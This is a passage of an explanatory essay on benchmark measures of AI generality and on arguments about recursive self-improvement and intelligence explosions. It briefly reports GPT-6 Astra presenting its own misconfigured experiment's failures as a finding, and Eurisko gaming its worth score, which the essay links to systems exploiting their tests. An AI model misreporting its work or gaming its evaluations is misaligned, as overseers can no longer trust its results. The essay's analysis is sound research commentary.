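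The argument for severity is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable long-term memory, so the weakest part can hold back the whole. How much a weakness matters for an AI agent surely varies with the job. An agent that fixes a bug in an afternoon loses little if it forgets the work by the next day, but one that has to learn a profession over a year would lose a great deal. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, though scores on unrelated tests can be close by chance. The same ten results put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, about a quarter of the way, or at zero, depending on how much a weakness is assumed to limit everything else.

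### Whether abilities rise and fall together

A single number would still be a fair summary if models that were better at one thing were usually better at everything else. This is roughly true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that one general factor, which he called g, explained the correlations.

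Epoch AI looked for the same pattern in AI models using rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two benchmarks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. If five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one benchmark and C, A, B, D, E on another, the rank correlation is 0.7. Across pairs of 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

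Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first principal component. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. With two benchmarks on the same scale, the first component accounts for all the variation if they correlate perfectly, half if they are uncorrelated, and 85 per cent if their correlation is 0.7.

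Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half the variation, with positive weights of similar size across the benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the first component usually captures 40 to 60 per cent. The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but poor at video and advanced mathematics, a pattern that a colleague of the analyst immediately recognised as Claude's. The five models at one end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

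Epoch describes two worlds that would both produce this result, with much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch takes the Claude component as mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

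### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI assumes a single dimension from the start. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

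Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95 per cent and 50 per cent. The same one-point difference in capability changes the score by 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, which is why a benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it.

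A computer estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark together, choosing the values whose predicted scores best fit the real ones. This makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those anchors are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Scores for a single field use the same scale, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well in that field as expected of a model that scores 170 overall.

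Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that rate, the two-point lead that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress, and the six-point gap between Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering equals about five months.

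Small gaps between scores are also uncertain. For o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 133 to 138. Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so existing scores can change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's score was 164 when Astra came out and 166 by late October. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the index. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

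The logistic curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability, and Epoch has to treat it as slightly less than perfect. With a slope of 1, counting it as 99 per cent puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and counting it as 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) drew attention to the effect of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice matters more as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

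The index covers only part of the continuum between narrow and general AI. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and Stockfish and AlphaFold cannot be tested on any of the benchmarks. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. The ten-ability score could in principle include such systems, but they would presumably all score near zero.

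### What might lie behind the general factor

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. Suppose two benchmarks rank three models from 2019 and three from 2025, and within each year they put the models in opposite orders. The rank correlation within each year is −1. But if every 2025 model beats every 2019 model on both benchmarks, the correlation across all six is +0.54. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, where one set of results runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

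Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release dates. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's improvement over time and analysed only how far each model stood above or below that line. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent. Release dates therefore inflated the general factor but did not fully explain it, at least in this small sample.

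Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised, even though a general factor remains. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those released in the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last figure rests on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

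As further evidence, Krakauer subtracted the general factor and examined what was left. Two hard reasoning benchmarks, in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still correlated at 0.59. So did two benchmarks of more routine work, school arithmetic and short programs, at 0.53. Correlations between the two groups were mostly negative, which Krakauer interprets as a split between reasoning and execution. But some negative correlations are inevitable when five scores have nearly equal weights in the general factor. What remains after the subtraction must add up to about zero, so the average correlation among the remainders has to be around −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The two positive correlations are more interesting than the negative ones, but they are weak evidence for two distinct kinds of ability.

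The general factor may also be a proxy for model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor largely reflects the number of weights in a model. Bigger models do better at almost everything, and human populations have no equivalent of this. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, it fitted the data better than the standard method from psychology, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method that extracts its factors directly from the scores. If Kearns is right, models differ along one main dimension partly because developers made some of them bigger, and the pattern may not come from a single faculty of intelligence.

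The same scale fits people badly because Epoch's formula gives each person or model a single capability value, and a higher value must mean a higher expected score on every benchmark. Most people can solve nearly all the visual puzzles in the original ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than chance on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, while many AI models have shown the reverse pattern.

A 2026 extension of the index avoids the contradiction by scoring each person or model separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. This requires much more data. Only about 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and the calculation gave consistent axes only with extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even a well-made profile can go out of date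 quickly. As of August 2026, the extension still placed human experts ahead of AI on abstract puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 the following month.

### Abilities defined in advance

The ADeLe Team, which published its evaluation method in *Nature* in 2026, objects to extracting abilities from correlations at all. If every model in a generation has an ability, or none does, that ability explains none of the differences between them and the analysis misses it. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so comparing their scores could not have revealed the gap. A strong general factor describes how models differ from one another, and a group of models could share one even if they were all unable to do the same large class of tasks.

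The results also depend on which models and tests the researchers include. The ADeLe Team notes that one analysis of language models found three underlying abilities, another found one, and Epoch, which used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, found two.

Its alternative starts with 18 abilities chosen beforehand, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. For each ability, experts wrote a scale for rating how much of it a task demands. A chemistry problem might need a high level of scientific knowledge but only a little reasoning. After rating every question on every scale, researchers can plot how often a model succeeds at each level of demand and see where its success rate drops. In the team's view, this settles the argument over whether AI can reason by showing that it can, up to a level that the method can identify for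 each model.

The team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks tested the abilities their designers said they did. The best match between the stated abilities and those the questions demanded was 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

A profile of this kind should predict how a model performs on tasks it has never attempted, and the team tested this on 15 models. For unfamiliar kinds of task, given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right half the time. This is useful evidence that the 18 abilities capture something real, although the method does not predict many individual failures.

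The ADeLe Team goes too far in saying that having one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with jaggedness. Epoch's first component left about half the variation unexplained, which leaves plenty of room for uneven performance. The team's results are also old for this field. The first version, from March 2025, includes no model stronger than OpenAI's o1 and none of the agents that now work for days at a time. The team acknowledges this and has asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

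### Why capability has no natural unit

Even if everyone accepted the same score, the size of the gaps between models would remain in doubt. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that these gaps are equal only because Epoch assumed a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well but would space the models differently. Epoch also has to assume that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data establish little more than the order of the models.

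This affects the overall picture less than it might seem to. The same essay found a correlation of about 0.97 between the models' index scores and their simple ranking, so another reasonable curve would produce a similar graph. The larger problem is that benchmark designers write tests hard enough to separate the current leading models, so a steady rise on the index could partly reflect their choice of tests.

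Progress across the same models can look steady or explosive depending on the unit of measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean a roughly sevenfold annual increase in time horizon. If capability were proportional to time horizon, according to the essay, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined.

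People have the same difficulty measuring their own abilities. The footballer Zinedine Zidane was plainly better than an average professional, but he did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder, and there is no unit for how much better he was. The gap would look too large if measured by winnings, and almost disappear if measured by sprint times.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

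Hong's tests on Epoch's own work followed an earlier round with slightly older models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to planning research projects. They graded the results against a checklist of what Epoch expects from an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65 per cent each.

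A score of 65 does not put the models two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier two-thirds of the requirements. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Latent Space reported that the same system scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. Mollick says the unevenness of its successor, Fable 5.2, is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts.

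Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Hong found a clear gap on Epoch's work tasks, where Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

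Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation, and a different set of tasks reverses the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering.

The index is best used to predict which of two models will do better. A model that leads by 10 points will probably outperform its rival on most tests of computer-based work, but a lead of one or two points is almost no guide to performance on a particular job. The size of a lead doesn't show how many times more capable one model is than another, and no score on the index marks AGI. Judging how broad a system is requires its results on separate abilities and the standard that each has to meet.

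Scores on work tasks can also change quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, partly because of better scaffolds. Human judges score the projects by comparing AI's work with a professional's. Epoch has already dropped a basic charting task from its own set because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, though the model averaged only 65 per cent on the remaining tasks.

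## Whether self-improvement needs or produces general intelligence

Today's best models are strong at coding and mathematics but weaker at judgement, and AI research needs all three. The oldest argument for an intelligence explosion does not have this problem because it starts with a machine with no weaknesses.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good needed only a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

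1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Better designers make proportionally better designs, so the improvements do not shrink from one machine to the next.
5. Each new machine designs another, many times over.
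6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought people would probably build the first such machine in the twentieth century. The third step includes "better than itself" because people built that machine, so if it can design better than they can, it can improve on the best thing they have made. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good left the repetition implicit.

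The argument depends mostly on two premises, that a general intellect can design machines and that better designers make proportionally better designs. The first is true by definition, since Good's machine is better at everything. But the argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines, so a machine that surpassed people at that and nothing else would satisfy the third step just as well. It would then produce better and better designers, but the argument doesn't establish whether those designers would be any good at medicine or law. Because Good assumed general intelligence at the start, he didn't show that self-improvement needs it or produces it.

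### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the argument more carefully. He distinguishes AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI that is more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that each would lead to the next within decades, unless a disaster, a lack of resources or a decision to stop prevented it. The move to superintelligence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

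If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, then after 49 generations the newest is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no system will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first, even if the process continues forever. Chalmers gives this halving as an example of how the thesis could fail. He also accepts that the argument may work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

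His evidence for the thesis is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns would stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, which is the subject of the thesis. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. It is also not obvious that Turing's advantage as a designer was small, or that his machines could design anything.

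Thorstad argues more broadly that rapid growth usually slows down. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones are harder, and measurements of research productivity in several fields fit this pattern. One slow component can also hold back a whole process: if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time were eliminated, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Chips face limits of heat, cost and atomic size. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced the evidence it requires.

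These are good reasons to doubt growth through many orders of magnitude, which is the claim Thorstad disputes. They are weaker reasons to doubt smaller growth. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and Chalmers needs his thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach a given goal. A system that only had to become competent at the tasks it now does badly might not need many generations.

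Replying in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also relayed a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other must identify a factual difference between them. Chalmers suggests two possible differences: a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much anyone can learn. AI designers might not face the same limits, but that is an engineering claim that Good's reasoning cannot establish.

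### A narrow builder and a general product

Thorstad's distinction between intelligence and design ability is a problem for Good's argument, but it helps in considering whether a system that is expert only at AI research could build a general one. If people can have one of these abilities without the other, machines might too.

Chalmers had already restated the argument without using the word "intelligence". Let G be an ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming might be one. Let H be some other ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If a large enough rise in G always brings a rise in H, then runaway growth in G will raise H too. This holds even if H rises more slowly than G. If G grew by 10 per cent a generation and a 100-fold rise in H required a 1,000-fold rise in G, the rise in H would take 73 generations,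 compared with 49 if the two rose in proportion.

Chalmers adds that the builder does not need H, as long as it can build systems that have it. Those systems could be what he calls "offshoots" from the main line of descent. Successive generations of AI researchers could therefore stay narrow while also producing general systems. He considers it an open question whether design ability brings the other abilities with it, and finds this more plausible for science than for happiness or wisdom.

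A process that lacks general intelligence can produce a system that has it. Natural selection produced human beings, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as design and testing with zero intelligence. Similarly, the procedure that trains language models to predict text contains no law or chemistry, yet the resulting models can discuss both. It is unclear from these cases how much time and computing power a narrow system would need to build a general one, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

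The builder would also need help from outside its own field. It could design a better way of learning, but its product would have to learn law from legal texts and cases, and a builder with no legal knowledge could not judge alone whether the product's legal advice had improved. It could use a benchmark, hire lawyers or ask another model. It is also unclear how narrow an expert in AI research could be. The job involves reading papers, doing statistics, planning projects and deciding which results matter, and current models often missed the key findings in Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

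### Whether the builder must be general

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, thought that some general intelligence had to come before self-improvement. His 2002 paper, written for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were then calling "Real AI", defines a "seed AI" as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He expected self-improvement to follow once such a system existed, and didn't see it as a shortcut to building one, because the process yields nothing until there is some intelligence for it to use.

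His reason is that intelligence consists of many parts that depend on one another. A person without a heart dies rather than becoming slightly less efficient, and a program that lacks most parts of a mind can't use the missing parts to work out what to add. He compares such a program to an optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster. A compiler applies a fixed set of routines and stops once it has made all the improvements they can find. If it optimised its own code, it would run faster but be no better at finding improvements.

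Yudkowsky expected the loop to start slowly. An early seed AI would improve small parts of itself, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers, who would still do most of the work. Later it would make the same kinds of improvement as they did, though less well. Eventually some of its changes would make it intelligent enough to see possibilities it had missed. Its other abilities would grow too. He pictures a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, on which a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise everything else, as Deep Blue's method of playing chess did not.

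Distinguishing the system that does the building from the system it builds answers part of this. Yudkowsky is right that a system with no ability to do research cannot start the loop. But that ability might be fairly narrow, and he partly concedes this when he suggests that an AI with a built-in sense for code, comparable to human sight, might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence. A builder also doesn't seem to need the thorough understanding of minds that he envisioned. The developers of language models built very broad systems without knowing in detail how the weights produce an answer. Chalmers makes a similar point in reply to a critic who thought that designing superhuman AI would require complete self-knowledge. He says that machine learning may reach intelligence by a quite different route. Yudkowsky's paper is also an early statement, and he wrote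 in a 2006 mailing list message that many of his opinions had changed since.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took nearly the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI development already consists of tasks, such as writing code, preparing data, running experiments and checking results, that specialised AI services can automate. Each improvement helps developers build the next service, so the technology improves recursively, although no system rewrites itself and no agent pursues goals beyond its own task. In time the services could cover everything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler regards the whole collection as a form of general intelligence.

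Suppose a customer wants translations from a language that no existing service handles. A general agent would learn the language. In Drexler's model, a development service would collect texts and recordings, then train, test and deploy a translator. The customer would get much the same result either way.

Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of idea in 2002, when he wrote that no sum of specialised systems could duplicate general intelligence. That is a fair objection to a fixed collection, which can't handle tasks outside its range, but it is much weaker against a collection that can add to itself. Drexler therefore gives the clearest "yes" to whether narrow experts could build something general, and in his model the result doesn't have to be a single system. Genewein and colleagues also allow for this. They treat large collectives of AI agents as a possible route to superintelligence, distinct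 from recursive improvement, and note that the two could happen together.

Drexler's model has been less accurate as a description of the industry. Developers have found it practical to train one broad model for many jobs, so the models that now help with AI research also write business plans and build websites. This doesn't refute Drexler, who argued that general agents were unnecessary, not that they were impossible. But it does mean that a purely narrow system for building AI is mostly hypothetical.

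Many AI researchers expect something in between, where the AI that builds better AI starts with one strong skill. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a path on which AI gradually takes over more programming, becomes more autonomous and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One said a model that was really good at coding would be most of the way to being very good at AI research. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

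### A few breakthroughs or thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one system would improve itself in all areas. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. "Foom" was their word for a very sudden take-off.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools for making tools. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

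The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Later in the debate he took a similar view of minds, defending the Cyc project on the grounds that intelligence depends more on knowing many things than on having a clever design.

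Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's engineers had better tools each year but the same brains.

Hanson's view creates a harder problem for the narrow builder than Yudkowsky's does. If general ability is mostly an accumulation of separate pieces of knowledge, expertise in AI research supplies very few of them. Even if the builder and its product are distinct, the knowledge still has to come from somewhere. Language models show one possible source, since their developers built a method that absorbed knowledge of subjects such as law and cookery from what other people had written, instead of typing in facts as Cyc's staff did. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a later review of the debate's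 predictions, judged that Hanson did better on the importance of human knowledge and Yudkowsky did better on how systems would develop, since developers mostly retrain them and reuse very little.

Small insights matter within AI research too. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many incremental changes and less from breakthroughs. One company might produce thousands of such insights by running thousands of AIs as researchers. Ord notes that recent economic models of self-improvement mostly describe this kind of growth, in which AI becomes more efficient and the same chips do more work. He calls it a "labour explosion" because the models do not describe any rise in intelligence. But copies of one AI model would share many blind spots. They would also be a poor substitute for Hanson's community of users, who discover a tool's weaknesses by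 trying to use it for their own purposes.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that nobody can improve intelligence in isolation, because it depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A newly made human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control its limbs, and might not survive more than a few days. Most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, which Chollet took as evidence that circumstances hold them back more than their brains do. Much of what makes modern people capable is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet argued that no individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own, but that civilisation as a whole may do so over many generations. An AI that designed other AIs would, in his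 view, be one more contributor.

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He observed that although science improves its own tools and its resources grow exponentially, it advances at a roughly steady pace.

In a reply published the following month, Yudkowsky argued that the theorem matters little in an orderly universe and that human brains can be far more general than chimpanzee brains without being perfectly general. Surroundings alone can't explain that difference, since chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn mathematics.

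Yudkowsky's 2002 paper responds to the point about science by calling human culture only "weakly" self-improving, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brains doing the work stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving system, the improvements would also make the improver more intelligent. The record of science is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if researchers became more able with each generation. Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison with culture could not show whether strong self-improvement would be slower than exponential early on or faster than exponential later.

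Chalmers had answered a similar objection in 2012. He argued that if intelligence depends on a body and a culture, developers can supply both, for example by giving an AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems. This answers the claim that software could never be intelligent, but it leaves much of Chollet's objection unanswered, because an AI would still need time to gather experience in those surroundings.

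On Chollet's view, a system that is expert only at AI research is specialised for the environment of a data centre. It could still design a method that learns well in other environments, just as AlphaGo Zero's developers built a system that played Go far better than they could. The distinction between builder and product therefore answers part of Chollet's argument, because a specialised builder need not pass on its specialisation to what it builds. But the product still needs experience. AlphaGo Zero could practise so quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas no one can run millions of trials a week of a new method for teaching children to read. A faster builder could produce better learners for such tasks, perhaps ones that need fewer trials, but each trial would still take as long as the children take to learn.

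## Self-improving systems built so far

A self-improving program needs a source of changes and a test for choosing which to keep. Researchers have built such programs for more than 40 years. Some modify their own rules, others modify their weights or scaffolds, and a few can modify the procedure that generates the changes. People have nearly always supplied the test, and their choice of test largely explains how widely each program's gains spread across tasks.

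### Eurisko's rules about rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any interesting concept. It found the primes by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors. Its discoveries then slowed, and Lenat blamed the rules, which suited AM's simple starting concepts better than the ones it had found.

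Lenat's program Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so that one rule could edit another. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat tried the program in several fields, including a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Eurisko simulated battles, altered the designs and derived new rules from the results. Lenat entered its fleets in the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. But he also reviewed and steered the program's work, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

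One rule gained a high worth score by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for other discoveries. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey, groups this case with recent systems that exploit flaws in their tests.

Eurisko also stalled when Lenat stopped guiding it. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown argued that AM had done well largely because he had used the programming language Lisp. A small change to a short mathematical program in Lisp often produces meaningful mathematics, whereas a small change to a rule of thumb usually produces nonsense. Lenat came to believe that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world and set out to provide it in Cyc. Almost everything known about Eurisko comes from his own accounts, so it is hard to check how much the program did alone.

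### Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero had a much better test, since the rules of Go determine who has won. Its neural network suggested promising moves for each position and estimated who would win. A search program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network's weights so that its suggestions better matched the moves the search chose, and its estimates better matched the results of the finished games. A stronger network made the search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

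When training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind let a new network take over generating practice games only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the current one. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

AlphaZero, which followed later in 2017, dropped this play-off and updated a single network continuously. The same method also worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it overtook Stockfish at chess within hours. DeepMind had to train a separate network from scratch for each game, so each finished player could play only one. Training improved AlphaZero's play but not its ability to learn, because the learning method stayed as people had designed it.

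### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that exists only on paper. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. One part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine changes its code only when it has proved that the change would lead to a better expected result than leaving the code alone and searching further. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. Its goal can be anything the axioms can express, so the design doesn't confine it to one kind of task.

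Nobody has found a practical way to build a Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running software tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse the agent when a project has a different setup, depending on how the underlying model was trained. AI can now write enormous formal proofs, such as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody has axioms from which to deduce how a language model will respond to a new tool. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems have relaxed the proof requirement and test each change by experiment instead.

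### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own scaffold while the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. The first version had one tool for running commands and another for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. Each later version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores poorly, and any archived version can become the parent of a new one.

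One round on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software, goes like this:

1. The program draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
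3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and hidden tests check its repairs. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent and ranks in the top two attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

In the draw, each version's weight is s ÷ (1 + n), where n is its number of working children. The value of s depends on a, the share of tasks it solves:

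s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5)))

Suppose the archive holds three versions:

| Version | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 3 | 0.012 | 3% |
| Newcomer | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| Current best | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |

The program is most likely to choose the new version as the parent because it has not yet explored what can be built from it. There is still a small chance that it will choose the original.

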